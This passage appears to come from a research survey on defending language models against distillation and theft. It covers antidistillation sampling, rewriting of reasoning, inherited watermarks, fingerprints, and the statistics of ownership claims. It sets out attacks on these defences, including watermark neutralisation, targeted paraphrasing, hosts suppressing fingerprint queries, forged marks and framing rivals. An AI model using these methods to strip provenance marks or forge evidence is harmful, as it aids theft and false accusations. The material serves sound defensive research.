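Providers can also change the answers a copier collects so that a model trained on them learns less, which researchers call antidistillation. Unlike the controls on reasoning, this would in principle let a provider keep showing its reasoning to everyone.

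Savani and colleagues try to limit copying by changing how the teacher model picks its tokens. They look for tokens that the teacher could plausibly write but would make a student model trained on them worse at some task, such as maths. Because the student is unknown, they use a smaller proxy model in its place, as Xu and colleagues later did in antidistillation fingerprinting.

Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on the task. Training the proxy on a token moves its weights a little in the direction that makes the token more likely, written ∇log p(token). For a small step, the resulting change in the task loss is proportional to the inner product

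⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(token)⟩,

which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. A positive value means that learning the token harms the proxy.

Working this out directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid that by reading the inner product the other way round. It also measures how quickly the token becomes more likely as the proxy's weights move in the direction that raises its loss. The provider can therefore damage a copy of the proxy slightly and see which tokens the damaged copy prefers:

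1. Before generating any text, the provider computes g = ∇ℓ(θ) and makes a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number.
2. For each new token, it runs both copies and computes Δ = (log p from the damaged copy − log p from the original proxy) / ε for the whole vocabulary.
3. It multiplies Δ by a strength setting λ, adds the result to the teacher's logits (after dividing them by the temperature) and samples as usual.

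In the earlier example, the three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is −0.5, +0.5 and 0 for these tokens, the adjusted logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The teacher then picks the first and second tokens with equal probability, about 45% each, whereas before it picked the first 67% of the time. A reader might notice nothing odd in any one choice, but a great many of them together harm the student.

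In the experiments, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and student were 3-billion-parameter models from different families. The researchers measured how far the teacher's accuracy had to fall before training on its reasoning left a student worse off than no distillation. Raising the temperature to make the teacher more erratic had this effect only when accuracy fell to 20%, whereas antidistillation sampling achieved it with the teacher still at 70%. The effect carried over from the proxy to a student with a different architecture, which matters because a provider can't choose the copier's model.

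This is much better than raising the temperature, but honest customers use the same altered teacher. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) observes that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to work. Accuracy scores can miss this damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also assess whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, because a customer may need to read it.

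### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues change the teacher's text rather than the teacher itself. After the teacher generates its reasoning and answer as usual, a second language model rewrites the reasoning, with instructions to make it less useful for training while preserving its meaning and the correct answer.

A plain description of this aim already works well as an instruction. To improve on it, the researchers have another model propose new instructions, based on a record of earlier ones and their scores. They score each proposal by training proxy students on the original reasoning and on the rewritten version, then adding up the accuracy that all the students lose with the rewritten version. They also developed methods that use gradients to adjust the text more directly, but these may work only against the proxies used to design them.

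The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or often improved. The improvement may occur because the second model corrects some of the teacher's mistakes when it rewrites the text, before the researchers score it. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger students learn the corrupted patterns more effectively. If this holds for larger models, the defence would work best against the copiers that providers worry about most.

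The same technique can leave evidence of copying. The rewriting model can insert an association between a trigger and a chosen response into the reasoning, and student models then learn it. Ma and colleagues report that they can detect this association with a few questions and essentially no false alarms.

Rewriting has other drawbacks for customers. The provider has to run a second model on each answer, which adds cost and delay. The final answer remains correct, but the provider has deliberately made the explanation less instructive. A student doing maths homework, or an engineer checking an AI system's decision, may want the original explanation for much the same reason a copier does. Accuracy tests would not measure whether the rewritten version serves them equally well.

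A provider could spare most honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, but it would first have to spot the copier, as with Xu and colleagues' mark. The copier can also notice the changes and discard the affected text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a game between the two sides and alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the rest stays coherent. Checking the final answers would do little to help a copier detect rewritten reasoning, because those answers are still correct.

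Further training may be a bigger threat. Most of these results measure the student straight after it has learned from the teacher's text, but a serious developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling by training a small student on reasoning poisoned at three strengths, then applying reinforcement learning. It concludes that such defences are easy to break, which is plausible because reinforcement learning could correct bad habits the student learned from the teacher. A large drop in accuracy after distillation alone is therefore weak evidence that the defence would hold against a well-equipped laboratory.

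### Where copiers can go instead

Access controls have one advantage over altered text, because a copier cannot train on output it never receives. But providers have to apply these controls to accounts, which are easy to replace. Anthropic describes resellers that spread traffic across its own API and several cloud platforms so that no single ban disrupts them much. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of success, since a high number may only mean that the copier has many accounts. The amount of useful data the copier obtains is a better measure, though harder to estimate.

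Copiers have also partly recovered or replaced the reasoning that providers withhold.

Even a provider with excellent defences can protect only its own models. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other developers, platforms and resellers adopt similar measures. Forcing a copier to use a weaker teacher is enough for a company that wants to protect its commercial lead, but it does much less to stop dangerous capabilities spreading without safeguards if another company's model is nearly as good. Interconnects notes that many APIs will do for routine work such as cleaning up training data, so the controls matter most for abilities that only a few leading models have.

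None of these measures affects weights that someone has already stolen. A thief who runs the model on private computers needs no account, sends no traffic through the provider's classifiers and can read all the model's reasoning. The thief can leave out any software that alters the answers and distil the stolen model without limits.

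## Whether the evidence survives a copier who expects it

Developers train models further, compress them to save money or merge them with other models, and any of these changes can weaken a mark by accident. A copier who expects a test can look for the change that does the most damage to the mark and the least to the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that researchers had mostly tested fingerprints against ordinary changes. Such tests give little evidence of what a determined copier could do.

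### Ordinary changes

Compression seems to be a minor threat to inherited watermarks, because compression harsh enough to make the mark hard to detect also damages the student model. Mild compression hardly affected the gradient method of Chang and colleagues. With a window of three preceding tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, crude 4-bit storage of the weights lowered detection from 95% to 25%, but it also lowered the students' GSM8K score from 71% to 45%. Deleting 30% of the weights lowered detection to 26% and the score to 29%. Further training is a greater threat, as the earlier results for students fine-tuned on clean text showed.

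Fingerprints in copied weights also tend to survive ordinary changes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that planted fingerprints still worked after quantisation, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. *SELF* (2025) compares models' weights, and its method still recognised a copy that fine-tuning had badly degraded. Deliberate attempts to fool the comparison made the model much less useful and barely changed the result. This is encouraging for owners who can see the suspect's weights.

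A mark or fingerprint that survives ordinary changes to a model may not survive an attack. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern behind its refusals of harmful requests. This pattern holds up well under common modifications, but the researchers had not tested it against an attack designed to alter it. *Radioactive Feedback* tests a mark hidden in a teacher's scores against both ordinary changes and attacks. The mark remained detectable after continued training, and targeted removal weakened it further.

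### Removing an inherited watermark

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic study of deliberate watermark removal in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They trained Llama students with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs written by the teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat. The copier could see the teacher's answers but not its token probabilities, and had neither the watermark key nor a detector.

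Pan and colleagues tried three approaches. In plain paraphrasing, another model rewrites the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. The other two approaches are targeted. The copier estimates which word choices the watermark favours, then counteracts those preferences either while paraphrasing the training text or while the finished student is writing. Pan and colleagues call the last approach neutralisation.

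The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter student and the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The window setting was n = 2, which means one preceding token, because Pan and colleagues include the token being chosen in n. MT-Bench tests conversational ability and is scored out of 10. The student scored 2.64 before distillation. The preparation times are averages over several watermark settings.

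| Removal method | Median p-value from 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench score | Preparation time on eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | None |
| Plain paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 32 hours |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37 hours |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 | 4 hours |

Plain paraphrasing left strong evidence of copying. Targeted paraphrasing left none, but the student lost more than three quarters of what it had gained from the teacher on MT-Bench. Neutralisation was by far the best choice for a copier. It kept the student's performance and needed little preparation, although it added about 3.4 seconds to a 500-token answer. The pattern was similar for SynthID-Text with the same window, except that plain paraphrasing raised the p-value from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.015.

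Neutralisation seems to have left some of the mark in place, although Pan and colleagues describe it as thorough removal. The median p-value after neutralisation was 0.10 with 10,000 tokens, 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. These correspond to about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations, which grow with the square root of the amount of text, as they would if a small bias remained. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 2 in 100,000. Sander and colleagues used much more text, 1.5 million tokens, in their 2024 API test. Targeted paraphrasing shows no such trend.

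Neutralisation also works only while the copier controls how the student generates text. If the copier publishes the student's weights, a tester can run the model without neutralisation and look for the watermark in the usual way.

Paraphrasing may now reduce the student's ability less than it did in this study. Chang and colleagues had a newer model rewrite a teacher's maths solutions before training. They found that this could hide the mark from tests of the student's text without making the student less able, although light rewriting was not enough when the window was one token. As with further training, a test that used the student's weights could still find traces. They did not try targeted removal against their gradient method, so nobody knows how well the best published detector would do against the best published attack.

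### The trade-off over window length

A longer window hinders targeted removal by making the watermark's preferences harder to work out, but Sander and colleagues found that it also makes them harder for the student to learn. Pan and colleagues tested a million tokens from students whose makers had not tried to remove the watermark. For the green-list mark, the median p-value was below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ at n = 2, about 10⁻²³ at n = 3 and 0.14 at n = 4. The SynthID-Text mark was already undetectable at n = 3.

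The main reason is again that long windows recur too rarely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible windows of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. In the experiments, the student picked up the watermark most strongly after the most common windows. Its choices looked almost unmarked after windows that made up less than about 1 in 20,000 of all windows in the training text.

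The copier has the same text as the student, so the repetition that teaches the student the watermark also lets the copier find it. The copier can concentrate on common windows, because the student learns very little of the watermark from rare ones. Cancelling the watermark need not damage the student's knowledge, because the watermark's effect after a common word such as "the" is much the same in every sentence, while what the student knows about a subject depends on the wider context.

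No setting in this study was safe for the provider. At n = 2 the student inherited a strong mark that neutralisation could mostly hide. At n = 3 it inherited a green-list mark that a tester could detect with enough text, but even plain paraphrasing raised the p-value to 0.86. At n = 4 it inherited no mark for the copier to remove.

Better detectors have since made longer windows more useful. With three preceding tokens (n = 4 in Pan and colleagues' convention), Chang and colleagues' gradient method caught 34% of students of a green-list teacher and did better with SynthID-Text. The 34% figure is for maths students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it is not directly comparable with Pan and colleagues' results. But it shows that students can inherit a mark that the ordinary detector misses. It is unclear whether a copier could work out and cancel a mark with such a long window.

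### Several watermarked teachers

A copier may unintentionally weaken a watermark by collecting answers from several providers. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from a teacher with a green-list watermark and 100,000 from one with a SynthID-Text watermark. The p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green-list watermark and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text.

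This looks mostly like dilution. The increase in the green-list p-value corresponds to a score about half as large, which a tester could offset with roughly four times as much text. When Pan and colleagues gave the two teachers opposite keys, so that every word on one green list was on the other's red list, the marks cancelled out and the p-value was 0.28. More text would not help in that case, but two providers who chose keys independently would be very unlikely to pick opposite ones.

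They also increased the number of teachers with random keys while holding the total amount of training text fixed. Detection became steadily harder, and the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same. A laboratory that buys answers from many providers could therefore become hard to trace with little loss of quality, and could truthfully say that it never tried to remove a watermark.

### When the host controls the answers

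Planted fingerprints face a different problem, because the suspected thief runs the model the owner is trying to test. Nasery and colleagues studied a malicious host that has the weights of a fingerprinted model and sells access to it. The host knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secret questions. It can alter the model, inspect every incoming question and change every answer. The researchers also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, since it would otherwise have little reason to steal this one.

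They attacked ten fingerprinting schemes in models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. In their summary, all the fingerprint questions failed for eight schemes, 94% failed for a ninth, and 65% failed for the tenth, a watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues train into a model's weights. The table gives results under lenient checks where the researchers reported them. Most of these checks accept the expected words anywhere in the answer. The last column shows the loss of accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks.

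| Scheme | What the owner relies on | Fingerprint questions that failed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A set reply to a strange instruction | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | An unlikely but sensible reply to a natural question | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Replies chosen by a hash function | 95% | Under 6% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A longer reply with a hidden message | 100% | Under 10% |
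| FPEdit | Pairs of short phrases edited into the weights | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about fictional novels | About 70% to 95% | Very little |
| RoFL, ProFLingo and MergePrint | Gibberish prompts found by automated search | Nearly 100% | Very little |
| Watermark trained into the weights | A bias towards certain words in answers about health | 65% | About 8% |

The host had a different way to defeat each kind of fingerprint. It could refuse gibberish prompts, because real customers hardly ever send them. It could suppress planted replies, because the model was unusually certain of them. An owner could train the fingerprint more weakly to try to reduce that certainty, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a host can also defeat planted replies by combining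 the answers of several models.

A test can still succeed, however, when most of its questions fail. Chain & Hash requires two matches out of ten. If each question has a 5% chance of producing a match, the owner would get at least two about 9% of the time. But the experiment used 128 planted pairs, and 5% of those is about six matches. If an unrelated model gave each expected answer once in 1,000 times, six or more matches would happen by chance only about five times in a billion. Accepting the word anywhere in an answer makes accidental matches more common. At a rate of 2% per question, an unrelated model would reach six matches about one time in 20. An owner with many planted pairs may therefore have useful evidence, but only after measuring how often unrelated models match under the same lenient rule.

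The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the watermark. Nasery and colleagues tested each 200-token answer separately, and the attack raised the median p-value from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05. Pooling 20 answers that each had a p-value of 0.05 would lower the p-value to about 10⁻¹³, if the tokens counted as independent evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues' own test pools 1,000 answers. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could pool answers, but warn that the host might then notice the secret subject and block questions about it. They consider this design more secure than the planted replies.

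### A fingerprint designed for a hostile host

Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, try to prevent two of these problems. A host may change the model's answers, and a thief who sees one secret question in court may share it with others, who then train their copies to forget it. Their solution keeps part of the secret outside the model:

1. A registration authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. It uses the key to create an encoder, a small network that turns ordinary text into a coded string.
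2. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from its coded form, with extra information for correcting errors.
3. In a dispute, a judge encodes a passage, sends the code to the suspect model and measures how closely the decoded answer resembles the original passage.

A thief who steals the weights does not get the encoder, and the judge can use a new passage in each case. Because the test measures similarity, the answer doesn't have to match word for word. Xiong and colleagues report that verification always succeeded on 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters, even under more than ten attacks. These included training the model to forget a disclosed passage, and deleting, replacing or paraphrasing words in its answers. A key that differed from the right one in a single place never worked.

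The fingerprint lowered the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks by only one point for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but by nine points for Mistral 7B. Two older fingerprints did more damage to every model in the comparison.

iSeal's main weakness is that its coded strings do not look like natural language. Nasery and colleagues defeated several schemes by refusing strange questions, and a host could probably refuse iSeal's questions in the same way. Xiong and colleagues concentrated on hosts that alter the model or its answers. iSeal also requires everyone to trust the judge and the registration authority, and it is designed for copied weights rather than distillation.

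### Marks in what a model does

Other researchers have responded to the watermark attacks by moving the mark away from word choice. Ma and colleagues hid an association between a trigger and a response in a teacher's rewritten reasoning, then tested whether a copier could remove it. They tried filtering the training text, paraphrasing it and using a distillation method designed to remove word-level watermarks. The association remained detectable in every case, and each attempt made the student worse at maths. Paraphrasing strengthened the mark, perhaps because it preserved the meaning that links the trigger to the response.

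This is good evidence that removing word-level biases does not remove every kind of mark. But the copier in these tests had only one teacher and did not know the hidden association. The owner checks for that association much as for a planted fingerprint, by asking a trigger question and looking for a set response. A host that suppresses suspiciously certain answers might therefore hide it, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

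*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) uses conversational behaviour to detect copying. The provider gives the teacher model a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question about what the user is trying to do. A student model trained on those answers learns to ask such questions too, and the provider can later count how often a suspected copy asks them. The test needs no access to token probabilities, and changing individual words would not necessarily remove the behaviour.

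The experiment used 63 small student models from three model families, trained on seven versions of the data. The marked teacher asked a follow-up question in 91% of its answers, and its students did so in 81%, 74% or 41% of theirs, depending on the family. Students of the unmarked teacher did so in less than 2%. When the provider marked only about a fifth of the training answers, the rates were still between 16% and 32%. A subtler mark, a comment on the user's likely aim without a question, also passed to students, but appeared in only 7% to 12% of their answers.

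Users did not seem to mind the marks. In a study with 20 participants, average ratings for the marked versions were within 0.22 points of the unmarked version's on a five-point scale. But the sample was small, and a habit that bothers few people in one session could become annoying in daily use.

*Asking Back* is less convincing as a defence against a copier who expects it. The researchers paraphrased the users' prompts but not the teacher's answers, and they tested no copier who was trying to remove the habit of asking follow-up questions. A copier who noticed the habit could edit it out of the training text. The method could also lead to false accusations, because many chatbots ask follow-up questions anyway. The student models in the study started from base models that rarely did, but a real suspect might have learned the habit from a different chatbot or from its developer's own instructions.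 The provider would need a comparison group of innocent chatbots, as with any other resemblance in style.

### Why a negative result clears nobody

A copier can produce a negative result in many ways, and the mixed-teacher experiments show that this can happen by accident. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one, even when the test is good. Suppose a tester thinks a suspect model is as likely to be a copy as not. With the rates from Chang and colleagues' hardest setting, 45% detection and 0.1% false positives, a positive result would raise the probability of copying from 50% to 99.8%, while a negative result would lower it only to 36%.

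If the copier's precautions reduced the detection rate to 1%, a negative result would leave the probability almost unchanged, at 49.8%, while a positive result would still raise it to 91%. The tester does not know which precautions the copier took, and so cannot say how much a negative result should lower the probability. A laboratory that cites a negative result as proof of innocence is therefore offering very little evidence, unless it also opens its weights and training records to inspection.

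Without the key, a copier cannot check directly whether distillation has removed a watermark. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a watermark trained into a model's weights that was detectable in 98% of cases in the teacher and 92% in a student of the same size. That student had learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which makes a mark unusually likely to carry over. The paper also describes watermarks that fully resist training as an open problem, so an owner cannot count on the mark surviving.

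A blind trial would answer the question much better than the existing experiments. An independent organiser could ask several well-resourced teams to train students close in size to leading commercial models. Some teams would use a watermarked teacher and try to hide it, and others would use unmarked or differently marked teachers. The testers would have only API access to the students and would have to fix their thresholds in advance. The organiser would then report how many copies the testers caught, how many other models they wrongly flagged, and how much ability the evading teams' students lost because of the evasion.

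Such a trial would need about 3,000 independent tests of innocent models to support a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even if none of them produced a false alarm. Watermark trials could use fewer models, because testers could score each innocent model against many decoy keys. The largest student models in these watermark experiments so far have about 8 billion parameters. The designers of existing marks could not respond to the attacks that broke them, and researchers proposing new marks chose which attacks to test.

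## What a positive test proves, and to whom

Suppose a provider tests a competitor's model for its watermark and gets a p-value of 0.001, a result that would rarely occur by chance. To prove theft of its model's abilities, the provider would have to show that the competitor's model learned from marked text, that the text came from the provider's own model, that the competitor collected it, that this broke an agreement or a law, and that the competitor gained something. The test helps with the first of these claims and hardly at all with the last three.

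### From the score to the accusation

Chang and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that the suspect's answers in the tested subject contain no information about the key. They argue that because the key is random and secret, the answers can depend on it only through the teacher's marked text. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the suspect trained on text made with the key.

This conclusion is narrow and fairly solid, but it leaves two possibilities open. The suspect may have learned from another student that had inherited the mark, not directly from the teacher. Or a company may be secretly forwarding its customers' questions to the teacher, which would produce marked answers without the company having trained a model. The second case should be easy to recognise, because a full-strength mark can be detected in single answers and a student's rarely can.

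A positive test does not identify who collected the text. Claude's watermark, for example, contains nothing about the customer. The collector could be the suspect model's developer, a contractor, a reseller or a stranger who published a dataset, and some of these people may never have accepted the provider's terms. A smaller p-value does not mean more copying, because a tester can shrink it by gathering more of the suspect model's answers. Only the suspect model's developer could measure how much the model gained from the marked text, by retraining it without that text and comparing the two versions.

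### Innocent inheritance

Customers post chatbot text on websites, in code repositories and in shared datasets, and more and more of it carries a watermark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that now watermark text. A developer that trains on the public web can pick up all three watermarks without prompting any of these companies' models.

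The strength of the mark partly indicates how it got into the suspect model. With a window of three tokens, for example, Chang and colleagues' method works only if a substantial share of the training text is marked. A positive result therefore suggests that marked text made up a good part of the suspect model's training text on that subject, which would seldom happen through stray web pages. Other marks are detectable at much lower shares, so the inference has to be made separately for each scheme. It also fails for shared datasets, since someone can publish a collection made up entirely of one model's answers. A model trained on that collection would carry as strong a mark as one trained on answers collected through fake accounts.

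The subject in which the mark appears can help show how the suspect model acquired it. Suppose the provider's logs show a group of accounts collecting answers to competition maths problems for weeks, and the suspect carries the mark in competition maths but not in travel advice. That pattern fits systematic collection better than training on web text that contained the provider's outputs, which would spread the mark more evenly across subjects. The missing mark in travel advice is weak evidence by itself.

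The best evidence would tie the suspect model to particular answers. A provider with access to the model's token probabilities could check whether the model predicts the answers sent to suspicious accounts better than similar watermarked answers sent to other customers. The provider could also plan ahead by watermarking the suspicious accounts' answers with a separate key. A model that carries that key's watermark must have learned from those answers, directly or indirectly, and the provider would then only have to show who controlled the accounts and where the answers went.

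### Shared weights and permission

A matching fingerprint shows that two models share weights. This is normal among public models, and the licence often permits it. If two companies both build on Llama, their models will resemble each other even though neither copied the other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* points out that a model can also have several ancestors, through successive rounds of fine-tuning or through merging, while many tests identify only the closest. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

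Most comparisons of weights are also symmetric, so they cannot show which model came first. Release dates usually settle this, but not when one of the models was private. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family. If each model is a point in space, and two children have moved away from their parent in unrelated directions, the lines from the parent to the children meet at about a right angle. At either child, the lines to its parent and its sibling are closer together, 45 degrees apart if both children moved equally far. The cosine of the angle is then about 0 at the parent and 0.71 at the child, so the model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

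The method correctly identified the parent model in 95.3% of cases among 176 language models, assuming the lineages declared on Hugging Face are correct. It was wrong in about one case in 21, so its results are useful in an investigation but too unreliable to decide one. Even when the method is right, the owner must still show that the copier had no licence or violated the one it had.

### How base rates change the result

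To calculate the probability that a flagged suspect copied the model, the tester needs the detection rate, the false-positive rate, and the base rate (the share of suspects that copied it).

The probability that a flagged model copied depends on how common copying is among the suspects. In Chang and colleagues' hardest setting, the test detects 45% of copies and falsely flags 0.1% of innocent models. If one suspect in ten copied, then out of 10,000 suspects the test flags 450 of the 1,000 that copied and 9 of the 9,000 that didn't, so the probability that a flagged model copied is 450/459, or 98%. If only one in a hundred copied, the test flags 45 of the 100 copies and about 10 of the 9,900 innocent models, and the probability falls to 82%.

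The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a test that detects 90% of copies and has a 3% false positive rate, roughly the rates Yang and colleagues reported for copies of reasoning models. This test catches twice as many copies, but a positive result is much weaker evidence of copying.

| Share of suspects that copied | Chance that a flagged model copied: 45% detection, 0.1% false positives | Chance that a flagged model copied: 90% detection, 3% false positives |
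|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 3% |

The right row depends on how the provider chose the model to test. If the provider already suspected a laboratory from usage logs, the first two rows are reasonable. If it is testing models in order from a public ranking, the last two are more realistic.

The 82% figure also depends on an accurate false-positive rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, the figure would fall to 48%, and telling the two rates apart would require testing a large number of models that are not copies.

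"Copied" in these calculations means only that the model learned from marked text. Researchers measure the false-positive rate on models that have seen no marked text, so it does not count models that learned from marked text innocently. If a third of the models that learned from marked text got it from public datasets, a 98% chance that a model learned from such text would mean only about a 65% chance that its developer collected the text deliberately.

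### Testing many suspects, keys or prompts

Someone who runs 20 tests on innocent models at a threshold of 0.01 has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the risk grows in the same way when a tester considers more possible parents for one suspect. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* gets the same effect by multiplying the p-value by the number of candidate teachers minus one, so 0.02 with four candidates becomes 0.06.

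Correcting for multiple tests adds a lot of computation when the tests rely on decoy keys. Suppose a provider has used ten keys and tries each on the suspect model. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 from one of them, which requires 9,999 decoys instead of 999. At the earlier figure of 450 hours for about 1,000 keys, preparing them would take one graphics processor about six months. Providers can do this, but a small company defending itself might struggle to repeat the work.

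Repeating a decoy test on new prompts gives the suspect only limited extra protection, because much of the chance in the test comes from which key was drawn. If an innocent model happens to use the real key's favoured words often, it will probably still do so when the prompts change. Two results of 0.01 with the same key therefore cannot be multiplied to give 0.0001. Testing with a second, independently drawn key would be a better check, provided that the copier collected answers under both keys.

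All these corrections assume that the tester reports every test. An outsider who sees only one successful result cannot know how many failures came before it.

### Forged marks

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* treats forgery as worse than erasure, because a forged mark becomes false evidence against a provider or a person. A forger can work out the green lists from marked text, or train a model on marked text until it produces the mark itself. *DITTO* (2025) uses the second method so that an attacker's model can write, for example, fake news that a detector attributes to the teacher model.

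The effect that exposes distillation therefore also makes the watermark a less reliable label on text. It gives an accused developer a possible defence, since the marked text it found on the web may never have come from the provider's model. A malicious rival could even frame a competitor without forging anything, by collecting genuine answers from the teacher and slipping them into a dataset it expects the competitor to use.

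*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a watermark designed to resist forgery. It uses a secret key to mark text and a separate key to check it, much like a digital signature. Text passes the check only if it closely resembles something the model wrote. This makes the check well suited to tracing quotations, but seems to rule it out for detecting distillation. A student model writes new text that resembles none of the teacher's answers, so if that text passed, the scheme would count it as a forgery. A provider may therefore need one watermark to authenticate text and another to detect student models.

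*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes a different defence, in which the provider chooses one of several keys at random for each answer. A forger who learns from the collected answers then reproduces a mixture of marks, which no genuine answer contains. A student model would learn the same mixture, with each mark weaker and harder to detect.

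### Owners who choose their evidence

Most research on model theft assumes an honest owner and a dishonest copier. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines dishonest accusers and honest suspects, using image classifiers. In the schemes it studies, an accuser shows a judge a set of images with unusual labels. If the suspect model gives those labels often enough, the judge concludes that the model is a copy.

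A dishonest accuser can prepare images that almost any classifier will mislabel in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained up to ten unrelated models and adjusted each image slightly until those models tended to make the same mistake on it. Models the accuser had never seen often made that mistake too. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service gave the expected wrong answers for about 68% of the images, above the threshold of every such scheme tested. Preparing a set of images took less than 20 minutes once the unrelated models were trained.

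The attack works even if the accuser has to register the evidence before the suspect model exists. Registration prevents an accuser from tailoring evidence to a particular suspect, but this evidence implicates nearly any model. *FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found existing model fingerprints vulnerable to false claims. A crude version for language models could exploit the fact that many chatbots give the same few answers when asked for a random number. A claimant could register such questions and later use the matching answers to accuse a competitor of copying its model.

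A watermark owner could cheat more simply by trying random keys on the suspect's text until one scores well. About one key in a thousand will give a p-value of 0.001 by chance, and the owner could then claim to have used that key all along.

### Committing in advance and using a neutral examiner

Publishing a hash of the watermark key before anyone could have trained the suspect prevents that last trick. The owner should also fix the subject, the number of questions and the threshold in advance, and disclose how many keys it has registered. Without that disclosure, it could register a thousand keys and later reveal only the one that happened to score highest. The key must also come from the same random procedure as the decoys. A provider that tried several keys and kept the one that gave the most natural text would break this rule, because unrelated models that write naturally might then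 score higher than they should.

To screen out evidence that would implicate any model, Liu and colleagues suggest that a neutral judge train several independent models and reject evidence that also identifies them as copies. For language models, the judge could often use existing models from unrelated developers. An accuser who can keep trying may eventually find evidence that implicates the suspect's model but none of the judge's, so the judge has to limit the number of attempts or charge for them.

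The judge could instead create the test questions. If the owner finds the fingerprint in a model rather than planting it, the judge needs to do this only when a dispute arises. But a planted fingerprint would require the judge to take part before every release, although the great majority of releases never lead to a dispute.

The examiner would also draw the decoys and query the suspect model through ordinary accounts, so that the model's developer could not prepare special answers. Chang and colleagues' test allows for this, since an authorised third party can run it in place of the owner.

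The provider still has to decide whether to publish the key. If it does, anyone can repeat the test, but copiers can use the key to strip the mark and forgers can use it to imitate the mark perfectly. If it keeps the key secret, everyone else has to trust the examiner. A provider that changes keys regularly could publish only retired keys. That would expose old text to forgery and help copiers remove the mark from models trained on that text, but newer text would stay protected.

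Public detection services let outsiders check a text without holding the key, but outsiders have to trust the provider's answer. Anthropic has promised to help users and other third parties detect Claude's marks, as the EU code of practice requires. A copier could use the same service to check whether text from a student model still triggers the detector. A clean result would not guarantee that the copying stays undetected, because the specialised tests find traces that an ordinary detector misses.

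### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Comparisons of public weights involve no secret key, so anyone with the files can repeat them. In the best-known dispute over such a comparison, that was not enough to produce agreement.

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. In a paper posted on GitHub on July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

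In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights are spread in each layer's attention matrices. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these values form a curve for each type of matrix. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward layers also looked similar. The researchers concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by expanding Qwen into a mixture of experts and training it further. They cited a documented case in which the curves stayed similar after Alibaba expanded one of its own models this way.

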